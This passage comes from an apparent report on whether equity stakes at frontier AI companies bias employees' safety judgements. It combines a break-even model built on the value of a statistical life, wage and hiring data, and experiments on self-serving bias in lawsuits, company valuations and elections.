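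Data labellers, who write and grade the examples that companies use to train models, are usually in the subcontractor's position, working for specialist suppliers or as freelancers. Perrigo (2023), in TIME's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, reported that the outsourcing firm Sama paid labellers in Kenya a take-home wage of about $1.32 to $2 an hour to read descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could build a filter for such text. At $2 an hour, a full-time year of 2,000 hours comes to $4,000.

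Suppliers now also recruit doctors, lawyers and programmers to do this work at far higher hourly rates, but these workers still get no share in the company's growth. The suppliers' owners do benefit from that growth. In 2025, Forbes counted the three founders of Mercor, which recruits such experts for AI companies, as billionaires at age 22.

### Age inside the companies

Mercor's founders are extreme cases. Dario Amodei was born in 1983, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta in 1984 and Sam Altman of OpenAI in 1985. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, was born in 1976 and Elon Musk in 1971. These leaders are mostly in their forties and fifties, but the ages of a few chief executives are a poor guide to the ages of thousands of employees.

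Seniority and joining date are the nearest available substitutes for age, but they can lead to opposite conclusions about whether older employees hold more equity. Older employees tend to have more senior jobs, which bring bigger grants. But a 27-year-old who joined Anthropic in 2023 may well have more equity than a 50-year-old executive who joined in 2026. The early employees with large fortunes may therefore include many young people, though nobody outside the companies can say how many.

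It may be getting harder for young people to join. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that junior posts made up a shrinking share of the company's technical hiring as its use of AI agents grew. By August, agents in interactive use were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Hiring managers had also begun to put more weight on autonomy and judgement and less on technical expertise.

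Felix Rieseberg, a hiring manager at Anthropic, is more hopeful. In *Hunger beats tenure* (2026), he argues that AI has made years of knowledge about programming tools less important, which gives junior engineers a large opportunity. He has stopped giving candidates traditional coding interviews because Claude, Anthropic's model, is now better at the tests. Both accounts could be right, since fewer junior engineers may get jobs while those who do achieve more than before. But Rieseberg is describing his own teams, while Wilmers and colleagues studied the whole company, so their finding is better evidence about how many young people will receive shares.

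### Young people elsewhere

Young Americans generally own few shares. The Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts* estimate that in the mid-2020s baby boomers, born between 1946 and 1964, owned roughly half of the shares and mutual funds that households held outside pensions, while people born since 1981 owned about a tenth. Some of this gap arises because people build up savings as they age. As a result of the gap, a rise in AI companies' share prices mostly benefits older households, though young people who work at the companies are an exception.

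There is also some evidence that AI has made it harder for young people to find work. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, to compare workers of the same age in jobs more and less exposed to AI, adjusting for changes that affected a whole employer. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed jobs. Employment of older workers in the same exposed jobs had held steady or risen.

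The 13% decline is relative to employment in the least exposed jobs. If that employment had grown from 100 to 110, employment in the most exposed jobs would have fallen from 100 to about 96. Young people would have lost about 4 existing jobs and missed out on about 10 new ones.

The main objection to this study is that other things changed at about the same time. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies cut back after overhiring during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar pattern when they excluded technology companies, which makes the cutbacks a less convincing explanation. Other causes remain possible, because young recruits in exposed jobs may be more vulnerable to a slowdown for reasons unrelated to AI.

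Other researchers found little effect. Gimbel, Kinder and colleagues (2025) at Yale's Budget Lab examined how fast the mix of occupations in the US workforce was changing and saw no clear disruption in the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of AI use to Danish employment records and found almost no effect on earnings or hours. Neither result directly contradicts the payroll study, because a fall among a small group of 22- to 25-year-olds might barely show in figures for a whole workforce. All three studies use data from 2025 or earlier, and AI models have become much more capable since then.

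Hana Ivanhoe of the anti-poverty charity Oxfam America told Fore that listings like Anthropic's make a few people richer "at the expense of everyone else". The employment studies support, at most, the narrower claim that some young people in jobs exposed to AI have lost opportunities. For them, working at an AI company rather than elsewhere could make a large difference. A 24-year-old programmer whom Anthropic hired in 2024 may have several million dollars in shares, while a classmate with similar skills may own no shares and face a worse job market.

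## What economic theory predicts a stake will do

When a company delays a model for safety reasons, its employees may lose money on their shares, but they may also become less likely to die in an AI disaster. Economists can put both effects in dollars, because governments use a standard figure to value small changes in the risk of death. Comparing the two roughly predicts when a purely selfish employee would support a delay. In the simplest version, a large stake can outweigh her own safety, but the prediction changes a lot if richer people value their lives more highly.

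### A selfish employee's break-even

The standard figure is the value of a statistical life. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation* explains it with an example. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay $10 million for one fewer death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now puts it at $14.2 million. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives the US health department's central figure as $14.1 million, within a range of $6.6 million to $21.5 million.

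Let W be the employee's stake, d the fraction by which a delay cuts its value, and V the value of a statistical life. The delay costs her d × W. If it also lowers her own chance of death by Δp, that is worth Δp × V to her. She breaks even when the two are equal:

Δp = d × W / V

If she holds a $10 million stake and the share price falls 10%, she loses $1 million. At a V of $14.2 million, the delay must cut her own chance of death by at least 7.0 percentage points to be worth the loss. If V were $13 million, close to the transport department's figure for 2023, the required cut would be 7.7 points. The health department's range for V puts it between 4.7 and 15 points.

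| Stake | Loss if the share price falls 10% | Break-even cut in own risk |
|---|---|---|
| Mara's 3,600 options | $63,000 | 0.4 points |
| Ben's RSUs, $1.66 million | $166,000 | 1.2 points |
| $10 million | $1 million | 7.0 points |
| Average Anthropic employee, $42.9 million | $4.4 million | 31 points |
| Anthropic founder, $19.7 billion | $1.97 billion | over 100 points |

The last row is impossible, since nobody's chance of death can fall by more than 100 points. This is a first sign that the formula breaks down for very large stakes. Tax lowers every figure. If the employee with $10 million would have paid 40% tax on her gains, she loses $600,000 after tax and breaks even at 4.2 points.

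These are high thresholds. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. According to the formula, an employee who believed the 5% figure would not give up a tenth of her $10 million even for a delay that eliminated the risk.

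The 10% fall is an assumption. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson 2026) calculates the future cash that would justify the companies' valuations, using a discount rate of 15% a year in the main case. At that rate, delaying all of a company's future cash by three months lowers its value by about 3.4%, and a nine-month delay lowers it by about 10%. A shorter delay could lower the value as much if customers moved to a rival in the meantime.

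A safety measure can also raise the share price. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) lists reputation, regulation and usefulness as commercial reasons to do safety research. For example, researchers first developed training on human feedback as a safety technique, and it also made chatbots more helpful. Of 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, 31 were about improving human feedback. None was about risks from interactions between AI systems, an area where Delaney and colleagues expected commercial incentives to stay weak. Shares may therefore give an employee a reason to support commercially useful safety work and neglect the rest.

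### When everyone's risk counts

The formula counts only the employee's own life, but an AI disaster could kill anyone. If a delay cut Anthropic's $1.1 trillion value by 10%, shareholders would lose $110 billion, or about $324 for each of the 340 million people in the United States. Dividing $324 by $14.2 million gives a break-even risk reduction of 0.0023 percentage points, or about 1 in 44,000. That is roughly 3,000 times lower than the threshold for the employee with $10 million, even without counting people outside the country. A delay that cut the risk by 1 percentage point would therefore be worthwhile for the public but not for her.

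Most people have selfish reasons to want more safety than an employee with equity does. Jones calculates that if a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the average American produces in a year. In most of the scenarios he tests, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk from AI is worthwhile even if people care only about themselves.

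Besides lowering the share value, a delay makes customers wait for whatever the model would have done for them. If the total cost were 100 times the shareholders' loss, the public's break-even would rise to 0.23 points, still only about a thirtieth of the employee's.

A more serious objection is that a delay could lead to more deaths. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) includes a scenario in which AI halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%. Each year of delay then adds half a percentage point to the average person's chance of dying, so a delay saves lives on balance only if each year of it cuts the risk of an AI disaster by more than that. In one version of the model, society should accept an extinction risk of up to 4.9% for AI that raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year, but up to 29% if the AI also halves the death rate. Young employees gain less from better medicine in the near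 term because their yearly risk of death is far below 1%, but they may also want it for their parents.

### How wealth changes the answer

So far V has been the same for everyone. US regulators use a single figure so that a rule protecting poor people counts for as much as one protecting the rich. But people with more money generally pay more for safety, and Kearsley assumes that V grows in proportion to income as the country gets richer.

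This changes the predictions for large stakes. Jones estimates that a year of life is worth about six years of consumption to an average American. Suppose the same ratio held for everyone, so that V was always six times what a person expects to consume over her lifetime. An employee whose entire wealth was in company shares would lose a tenth of her lifetime consumption if the price fell 10%. Her break-even would be 10% / 6, or about 1.7 percentage points, whether she had $10 million or $10 billion. It would be lower if she also had savings or a good salary.

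Jones's own model goes further, because the ratio itself rises with consumption. If c is a person's consumption as a multiple of the average, a year of life is worth

v(c) = ū × c^(γ − 1) − 1 / (γ − 1)

years of that consumption. Here γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to her, and ū is a constant that makes v equal six for the average person. If γ is 2, ū is 7 and the formula becomes 7c − 1. Someone who consumes four times the average would then value a year of life at 27 years of consumption, and her break-even would fall to about 0.4 points. Jones concludes that rich people should be much less willing than poor people to gamble with their lives for growth.

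The model therefore predicts that the employees with the most shares should be the most willing to take risks if V is fixed, but the most careful if V rises with wealth, as it does in Jones's version. Which prediction is more accurate probably depends on how certain the wealth is. An employee who has sold $10 million of shares can already spend more, which raises her V. An employee with $10 million of unvested RSUs still lives on her salary and may never collect, so her V has risen less, and all of the $10 million is still exposed to a fall in the share price. The theory gives most reason to worry about employees with large stakes that they have not been able to sell.

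### Large risks and ruined companies

Regulators designed V for small risks. The rules that the EPA evaluates typically change a person's risk of death by up to 1 in 1,000 a year, and a change of 7 percentage points is 70 times that. The agency also warns that V does not measure what anyone would pay to avoid certain death.

For large risks, the formula is inaccurate partly because paying for safety makes a person poorer, and losing each further dollar then matters more to her. In Jones's model with γ at 2, if a delay that removed all danger cost an average person 10% of her lifetime consumption, she would break even if it removed 1.9 percentage points of risk, close to the 1.7 that the simple formula gives. If it cost her half, she would break even at 16.7 points, double the formula's 8.3.

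The "dead-anyway" effect works in the opposite direction. The more likely people are to die, the more they will pay for a given cut in risk, because money is worth less to them if they die. Pratt and Zeckhauser named the effect in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, and Breyer and Felder (2005) re-examined it in *Mortality Risk and the Value of a Statistical Life*. If money has no value after death, V must be divided by the chance of survival, so a 10% risk of death raises V by 11% and a 50% risk doubles it. The effect is weaker for ordinary deaths because people care about their heirs, but human extinction would leave no heirs.

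A disaster would also destroy the value of the shares. For extinction this adds nothing to the calculation, because V already includes everything the employee could have bought if she had lived. A disaster that she survives is different. Suppose criminals used the company's model in a huge cyberattack and governments shut the company down. If Δq is the amount by which a delay lowers the chance of such an event, she gains from the delay when

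Δp × V + Δq × W > d × W

Even if her life is in no danger, an employee who holds shares breaks even on a delay when the reduction in the chance of ruin (Δq) equals the fraction of the share price lost (d). A delay that costs 10% of the share price is therefore worthwhile if it cuts the chance of ruin by more than 10 percentage points. This assumes that investors do not know about the danger, since otherwise the share price would already reflect it. Shares give staff a reason to prevent accidents that would bankrupt the company. But shareholders cannot lose more than the company is worth, so if an accident at a $1.1 trillion company did $10 trillion of damage, other people would bear most of it.

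### One employee among thousands

All of this assumes the employee can decide whether to delay the release, and very few can. Someone with $10 million of shares in a $1.1 trillion company owns about one part in 110,000 of it. If she works all weekend and makes the company $1 million more valuable, her own shares rise by about $9. Economists call this the free-rider problem, because each employee gains from her colleagues' efforts whether or not she works hard herself. It is a reason to doubt that shares motivate ordinary staff directly, although researchers have measured some effects of staff options in other industries.

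The free-rider problem affects objections to a release as well, in a less obvious way. If an employee's objection has only a small chance π of causing a delay, her expected loss on the shares is small, but so is her expected gain in safety. Both shrink by the same proportion, so her break-even stays the same. The personal cost of objecting does not shrink. If there is a chance f that she loses her job over it, and U is her unvested equity, a selfish employee objects only when

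π × (Δp × V − d × W) > f × U

Suppose her $10 million stake is all unvested, and her objection has a 1% chance of causing a delay and a 5% chance of getting her dismissed. The expected cost of objecting is $500,000, so the amount in brackets would have to exceed $50 million to justify it. That amount can never exceed V, which is $14.2 million, so she should keep quiet however dangerous the model is. If the chance of dismissal were 0.1%, she would object to a release that raised her risk of death by more than about 14 points. For most employees, then, the risk of dismissal matters far more than any effect their objection would have on the share price.

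A stake could also affect what employees believe as a group. A 10% fall in the share price would cost Anthropic's 5,300 employees about $23 billion in total, so if a researcher worries that a release is unsafe, almost every colleague she talks to would prefer her to be wrong. An employee who decides the release is safe feels better about her job and her shares, and she has little to lose if she is mistaken, because her opinion alone hardly changes what the company does. But if thousands of employees make the same mistake, it can change the company's decision. Economic theory explains why employees are tempted to believe a release is safe, but it doesn't predict how often they give in to that temptation.

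### The price of leaving

An employee with $20 million of equity that vests evenly each month over four years earns about $417,000 of it a month. If she resigns before any of it vests, she forfeits all $20 million, and if she waits a year, she forfeits $15 million. She can put off the choice between her conscience and the unvested equity by deciding each month to stay for one more, which earns her another $417,000 plus her salary.

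At a V of $14.2 million, an employee should give up $417,000 for her own safety only if doing so lowers her risk of death by at least 2.9 percentage points. Resigning would barely change that risk, because the company could replace her. A selfish employee would therefore never resign to protect herself, and anyone who gives up such a sum must have other reasons, such as conscience, exhaustion or a better offer.

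At the listing, Anthropic employees held an average of about $16 million each in unvested RSUs, which would come to $335,000 a month over four years. How much an employee loses by leaving also depends on where she goes. If she would forfeit $20 million and a rival offers her $15 million of its own equity, she gives up only $5 million. A university or a charity cannot make such an offer. Unvested equity therefore does little to stop employees from moving between AI companies but strongly discourages them from leaving the industry, which is what someone worried about AI in general would want to do.

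### Why options reward gambles

Options can make a risky decision attractive even when it lowers the company's expected value. Suppose a share is worth $100 and the company can either wait, which leaves the price unchanged, or rush out a new model. Rushing has a 40% chance of raising the price to $150 and a 60% chance of cutting it to $50, so the expected share price is $90.

| Award | Value if the company waits | Average value if it rushes | Change |
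|---|---|---|---|
| RSU | $100 | $90 | −$10 |
| Option, exercise price $100 | $0 | $20 | +$20 |
| Option, exercise price $2.91 | $97.09 | $87.09 | −$10 |

The person with the $100 option gains $50 if the price rises and loses nothing if it falls, so she should want to rush. Economists call this payoff convex. The RSU holder bears the losses as well as the gains, so he should want to wait. Someone with Anthropic's average option should also want to wait, because that option behaves like a share. The incentive to rush is mainly a problem among recent recruits whose exercise price is close to the current share price.

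People with most of their wealth in one company also have a reason to dislike gambles. To an investor with many other shares, a stake equally likely to end up worth $50 or $150 is worth about $100. To an employee with nothing else, it could be worth about $87, if each doubling of her wealth adds the same amount to her well-being. RSUs can therefore make staff more cautious than outside investors about decisions that might ruin the company.

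### Selling shares, or keeping them as insurance

The simplest way to weaken a stake's influence is to sell shares. Ignoring tax, suppose the employee with the $10 million stake sells $8 million of it and buys a fund that holds shares in many companies. A 10% fall in her employer's share price now costs her $200,000. If the fund also fell 1% on the same news, perhaps because it owned other AI companies, she would lose another $80,000. Her break-even falls from 7.0 points to 2.0. Donating shares has a less predictable effect, since the donor may still care how much her chosen charities receive.

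An employee who expects AI to go badly for people like her may still have a good reason to keep her shares. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models AI shares as insurance against losing work to AI. Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, wrote the paper's preface and had AI agents write most of the rest.

In the model, there is a small chance each year of a sudden leap in what AI can do. After a leap, total consumption rises by 50%, but the typical household's share of it halves, so the household consumes 25% less. Dividends on AI shares rise to 3.2 times what they were. The shares pay most when the household most needs money, and investors will pay extra for that insurance. If the chance of a leap is 1% a year, AI shares cost 26.5 times their dividends and other shares 13.3 times. The insurance is useless in an extinction, so if a fifth of the leaps kill everyone, the figures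 fall to 20.5 and 12.0.

Such a leap could end the career of a programmer who earns $300,000 a year and has $1 million of AI shares. It could also add $2.2 million to the value of her shares, about seven years' pay, if their price rose as much as the dividends. Because the shares would partly insure her against losing her career, keeping them would not show that she thinks AI is safe, or even that she is optimistic about it. A fund of several AI companies would protect her better than her own employer's shares, because if a rival wins the race, she may lose her job and her savings together.

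Chen also gives an example in which a good outcome is more than twice as likely as a bad one, but a cautious household still prefers to block AI because it cannot buy the founders' stakes and unlisted shares that would protect it. If it could buy them, it would let AI go ahead. Employees of frontier AI companies already have these shares, so they might want faster progress than the public does because they have insurance that others lack, even if they judge every risk correctly. Chen acknowledges in the preface that the result is incorrect as written and holds only if the model leaves out extinction, so the result can help explain disagreements about jobs and income but not about survival.

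### Responsible people in an irresponsible company

*Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, argues that a company could take risks that nearly all its staff oppose, because it can lose no more if the world ends than if it goes bankrupt. By this reasoning, a company that cares only about money should accept a 10% chance of destroying the world to avoid a certain loss of 20% of its market share.

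If a selfish employee of the company values her life (V) at a fixed $14.2 million, avoiding a 10-percentage-point risk of death is worth $1.42 million to her. She would therefore rather take that risk than lose 20% of her stake if she holds more than about $7.1 million in shares. If V is instead six times her lifetime consumption, she should refuse the risk whatever the size of her stake. The essay assumes that employees would refuse, and suggests several ways the company could go ahead regardless.

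Hiring can leave a company with employees who underestimate the danger. For example, 100 qualified candidates might have estimates of the danger spread evenly between 0% and 20%, when the truth is 10%. If only those who put it below 5% take the job, the company gets 25 employees whose average estimate is 2.5%. All of them are sincere, and no manager has had to persuade or threaten anyone. The company may also divide information among teams, so that each team knows about a different warning sign but nobody sees the whole danger.

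Dissent is the mechanism that depends most on equity. An employee thinking of refusing to take part would expect the company to replace her with someone willing, so she would lose her unvested shares and change nothing. All her colleagues may think the same, even though together they could stop the project. According to the essay, refusing still has some effect, because replacing people causes delays and the replacements are usually less skilled.

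A commenter who writes as an OpenAI employee accepts parts of this. The commenter says that many people who worry about extinction refuse to join OpenAI and that others leave because of the stress. But the commenter doubts that splitting up information among staff explains much, and says that the company rarely dismisses people for caring about the risk and that more senior staff often care more about doing important work than about money. The commenter also guesses that the vast majority of OpenAI's staff do not take extinction from AI seriously. If so, the company is not overriding its employees' wishes. Selective hiring may explain their lack of concern, but they may also have considered the arguments and found them weak.

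The essay presents the mechanisms only as proof that such a company could exist, and allows that the overall effect inside real companies might even favour responsible behaviour. Bias would be hard to rule out because, as noted in the discussion under the essay, a critic who finds no sign of biased hiring can always suggest that the bias works more indirectly.

Another commenter thinks the essay misses an explanation at least as important. Many employees believe that their company makes the world safer by staying in business, since a less careful rival would otherwise take its place. On that view, a risky release that keeps the company competitive can be the responsible choice, and an employee can support it without thinking of her shares. The commenter finds it worrying that people at so many AI companies believe this, because the companies cannot all be more careful than their average rival.

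## Experiments on whether money at stake changes judgement

According to economic theory, equity gives employees a reason to hope that a release is safe. Experiments can test whether hoping for an answer makes people more likely to believe it. Researchers assign the stakes at random, so any later difference in judgement comes from the stake or from chance. The four experiments below concern a lawsuit, the sale of a company, an election and economic policy, and none involves AI.

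### Telling a lie from a sincere belief

Suppose two employees with shares tell a journalist that a new model is almost certainly safe. The first privately puts the risk of a disaster at 10% and wants to protect the share price. Her bias is strategic, because she knows she is misleading people. The second has persuaded himself that the risk is close to zero, so his bias is sincere. The threat of punishment for lying might stop her, but it would have no effect on him because he thinks he is telling the truth.

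An experiment can distinguish lying from sincere bias by asking people again in private, paying them for accuracy, and making sure the answer cannot affect their stake. Someone who was lying can now earn money by telling the truth, so her bias should disappear. If people stay biased, they probably believe what they say. But a person might also repeat her public answer to seem consistent, particularly if the reward for accuracy is small.

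### One accident, two sides

In *Creating Convergence* (1997), Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff had 98 MBA students negotiate in pairs over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. They randomly assigned one student in each pair to be the plaintiff, who was suing for $100,000, and the other to be the defendant. Both students read the same 27 pages of testimony and background. A judge who had read the same pages had awarded the plaintiff $30,560, but the students did not know the figure.

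Each student first guessed the award and earned money or points towards a course grade if the guess was close. The pair then had 30 minutes to settle. Every five minutes without a deal cost each side $5,000 in legal fees, and if they never agreed, the judge's award applied. The plaintiff's grade went up with the money she received, and the defendant's went down with the money he paid.

In the 26 pairs that negotiated without further instructions, plaintiffs guessed $21,783 more than defendants on average, a gap of about 71% of the real award. In earlier experiments of this kind, plaintiffs' guesses were almost twice as high as defendants'. Students were rewarded only for accuracy at this stage, so exaggerating would have lost them money or marks. They therefore appear to have believed their biased guesses.

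Failing to settle was expensive, and the pairs who failed had also disagreed more in their guesses. Across all 49 pairs, including 23 that received an extra exercise, the guesses had differed by an average of $6,562 among pairs who settled and $41,800 among the ten who did not.

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) attributes the bias to people evaluating information selectively. An earlier version of the experiment supports this, because students' guesses differed much less when they learned which side they were on only after reading the case. An employee of an AI company is more like the students who knew their side first, because she usually has her shares before she sees a worrying test result.

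However, every plaintiff in this experiment had both a role to play and a reward for winning, so the results can't separate the bias caused by the reward from the bias caused by being on a side.

### Valuing a company for a client

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, separated the effect of an adviser's role from the effect of money. They recruited 112 people in Pittsburgh and put them in groups of four: a buyer, a seller, and an agent to advise each of them. All four read the same material about a company for sale. The agents gave public advice on the price, and the buyer and seller then negotiated.

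Agents also gave a private valuation that only the experimenter saw. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at $14 million, and an agent whose private figure was within $3 million of that earned an extra $3. The two sides were no closer together in private than in public, which suggests that agents had not been exaggerating publicly to help their clients.

| Average figure given by agents | Buyers' agents | Sellers' agents | Gap |
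|---|---|---|---|
| Public: most a buyer should pay | $12.6 million | $20.0 million | $7.4 million |
| Public: least a seller should accept | $9.4 million | $16.2 million | $6.8 million |
| Private: what the company is worth | $9.8 million | $17.6 million | $7.8 million |

The agents knew they were biased but greatly underestimated how much. Sellers' agents thought their role had raised their private valuation by $0.89 million, and buyers' agents thought theirs had lowered it by $0.13 million. Together, these estimates account for about $1 million of a $7.8 million gap.

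Moore and colleagues also varied how they paid the agents. Some received a flat $9. Others received $3 plus a payment that rose as their client got a better price. A third group received $3 plus up to $10 of "future business", which the client could award after the negotiation. The type of pay made no significant difference to the bias, although they had expected a financial interest in the price to increase it. Agents on the flat fee, who gained nothing from a high or low price, were biased too.

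This is the most important null result for the debate about equity, but the experiment was small. It had 56 agents across six combinations of role and pay, about nine in each, so it could easily have missed a modest effect of money. Pay did change some public behaviour. Agents hoping for future business endorsed their client's own valuation only 17% of the time, compared with about half in the other groups, and two thirds of the changes they suggested were more extreme than the client's proposal.

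Moore and colleagues suggest that money may affect beliefs less than loyalty does because it gives people an easy excuse for what they argue. An agent who has argued for a high price can tell herself she did it for the fee and keep her own opinion. Without that excuse, she may feel like a hypocrite unless she comes to believe her own argument.

In a second experiment with another 112 people, every agent received a flat $9, and some got to know their clients first. Sellers' agents privately valued the company at $16.5 million and buyers' agents at $11.3 million. Agents who never met their client appeared less biased than the rest, but the difference could have been due to chance.

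Moore and colleagues also gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half imagined that they worked for an outside investor. The first group approved 29% of the company's accounts and the second 21%, a statistically significant difference. The two groups' own valuations did not differ significantly. The auditors had no money at stake and no reward for accuracy, so the experiment cannot show whether their bias was strategic or sincere.

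### Shares before an election

Before the Israeli election of March 2015, Jha and Shayo (2019, *Valuing Peace*) randomly assigned 1,036 of 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters to receive either real financial assets that tracked Israeli or Palestinian shares, or vouchers to invest. Each holding was worth about $50 or $100. The other 309 voters received nothing. For up to seven weeks, participants could trade a tenth of their holding each week, and they lost that tenth if they didn't enter a decision.

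Both Israeli and Palestinian shares tend to rise when peace negotiations make progress. The assets therefore gave their owners a small financial interest in the success of Israel's left-wing parties, which are distinguished mainly by their support for negotiations.

In the group offered assets, 30.9% voted for the left and 31.2% for the right, compared with 24.8% and 35.8% of the others. After Jha and Shayo adjusted for past votes and other characteristics, the offer raised the left's share by 5.9 percentage points and lowered the right's by 4.4, although only the left's gain was statistically significant by the usual standard. These figures include the fifth of the group who never took up their assets, so the effect on people who did was probably larger.

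Jha and Shayo cashed out a third of the group just before election day to test whether people were voting only to benefit their own portfolios. These voters no longer gained if share prices rose, but their votes had shifted at least as much as those of people who still held assets. Participants also had little reason to give answers they thought the researchers wanted, because the political questions came in surveys that seemed unrelated to the investment study. Only one participant mentioned the elections when asked what researchers could learn from the investment study.

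Their views really seem to have changed. People who had been offered assets were more likely to think that a peace agreement would help Israel's economy, but no more likely to think that it would help them personally. They also read more financial news. Jha and Shayo estimate that greater attention to economic issues and a more favourable view of peace's economic effects together explain about 30% of the increased support for peace initiatives.

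Owning shares may therefore change beliefs by changing what people pay attention to, which is different from motivated reasoning. The new beliefs could even be more accurate. An employee who follows her AI company's share price might learn a lot about its customers and rivals, and conclude that delays do more harm than she had thought, without distorting any evidence about safety. But if she spends less time reading about accidents as a result, her beliefs could still become less accurate overall.

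A year later, Jha and Shayo surveyed 943 of the original participants. Those who had been offered assets were still 4.9 percentage points more likely to favour the left. Their support for concessions in a peace deal was also slightly higher, but by then the difference was not statistically significant.

### Real money, fantasy money and baseball

Shayo ran a similar experiment in England with Yotam Margalit in 2016. They wanted to learn which part of the experience of investing changes people's views, and reported the results in *How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences*. One group invested £50 in company shares over six weeks. A second made the same decisions with fantasy money, and a third invested a real £50 in assets tied to the performance of American baseball teams. A control group of 520 people did not invest. More than 60% of the participants had never owned shares.

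Margalit and Shayo measured views on fairness, redistribution and whether success depends on luck or merit. The figures in the table come from an early draft of their paper, *How do Markets Shape Preferences?* (2017). The standard error is roughly how far an estimate is likely to be off by chance.

| Investment | People assigned | Shift to the right, as a share of the gap between Labour and Conservative voters | Standard error |
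|---|---|---|---|
| Shares, real money | 1,560 | 11.6% | 5.3 points |
| Shares, fantasy money | 311 | 5.0% | 7.3 points |
| Baseball teams, real money | 312 | 3.8% | 7.6 points |

Only the shift among people who invested real money in shares was statistically significant. Margalit and Shayo conclude that the effect is largest when people have a real financial stake in the stock market. Of the four experiments, this one provides the best evidence that the money itself matters, but the evidence is weak. The other two groups were much smaller, so their estimates are less precise, and the 6.6-point difference between real and fantasy money could be due to chance.

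*How financial markets shape social values and political views*, the researchers' summary of their study on VoxEU, reports that the shift largely persisted a year later and had little to do with whether participants had made money. Participants with real shares were also about 7.5 percentage points more likely to support letting people invest part of their national insurance contributions in the stock market. Their views on spending for the unemployed and their tolerance of risk did not change.

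People in both countries moved towards policies that investors might be expected to favour, which meant moving left in Israel and right in England. Other financial incentives can have less obvious effects. In *Markets and morality*, Chen and Reinhart (2025) randomly assigned workers in several countries to different pay conditions. In low-income countries, workers who competed for their pay became more committed to moral rules, as opposed to judging actions by their consequences, especially when considering how outsiders should be treated. A financial stake may therefore not always make people more selfish.

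### Warnings, accuracy pay and disclosure

In earlier research, Babcock and colleagues told disputants about the bias, but this did not reduce it or make the pairs more likely to settle. The disputants expected the other side to be biased but thought they were immune. The auditors in Moore and colleagues' study also had a warning of sorts, because the consent form they signed was headed "Auditor independence and bias". They had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that closed after its conviction for obstructing justice. They still approved more accounts when they imagined working for the company.

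Paying for accuracy did not remove the bias either, in the lawsuit or in the company valuations. The sums were small, but participants were also poor at judging when they were right. In Moore and colleagues' final experiment, 57% of agents bet that their private valuation was within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, and only 25% were correct. A larger reward might make people try harder, but it would not give them information about which of their beliefs were wrong.

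Babcock and colleagues did have success with a simple exercise, asking 23 of their 49 pairs to write down the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating.

| | No exercise | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's guess minus defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that settled | 65% | 96% |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Babcock and colleagues conclude that the exercise eliminated the bias. The remaining gap was too small to distinguish from zero, but its standard error was about $6,100, so a true gap of $10,000 would also fit the data. The instructions told plaintiffs that awards are often lower than they expect and told defendants that awards are often higher, so some students may simply have adjusted their guesses. This probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, because warnings had failed before.

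Disclosure is meant to help the audience discount what a biased person says, but it may also change how that person behaves. Cain, whose dissertation on conflicts of interest examined the shortcomings of disclosure, ran an experiment with Loewenstein and Moore in which advisers helped other people estimate the value of a jar of coins. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. Those who had to disclose this incentive gave more inflated advice than those who did not, and listeners failed to discount it enough. Some advisers may have felt free to exaggerate once the listener had been warned.

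### From $100 to $42.9 million

The average Anthropic employee's $42.9 million stake is more than 400,000 times the largest holding in the Israeli experiment. Scaling the effects up in proportion would be a mistake, because Jha and Shayo found that $50 in assets changed votes almost as much as $100 did, and people valuing companies were biased even without a financial stake in the price. However, a sum that could pay for a house or an early retirement may create motives that $100 does not, and Jha and Shayo say their results do not rule this out.

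AI employees also hold their stakes for years, whereas the experiments lasted between half an hour and seven weeks. More time could strengthen the effect, because employees make repeated decisions and defend them in public. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) developed a theory of "moral seduction" in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* to explain why professionals are often unaware of how far conflicts of interest have compromised them. Selling the shares may not reverse the effect quickly, since the voters in Israel whose assets had been cashed out did not return to their old views.

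The evidence that specialists resist the bias better than students is weak. The auditors had worked in the profession for five years on average, and neither age nor experience affected their results. Stark and Milyavsky, who studied 468 law students assigned to one side of a simulated injury case, cite earlier research in which lawyers were also prone to overconfidence and self-serving judgements. Research described by Carnegie Mellon University found motivated bias among physicians and a similar pattern among financial planners.

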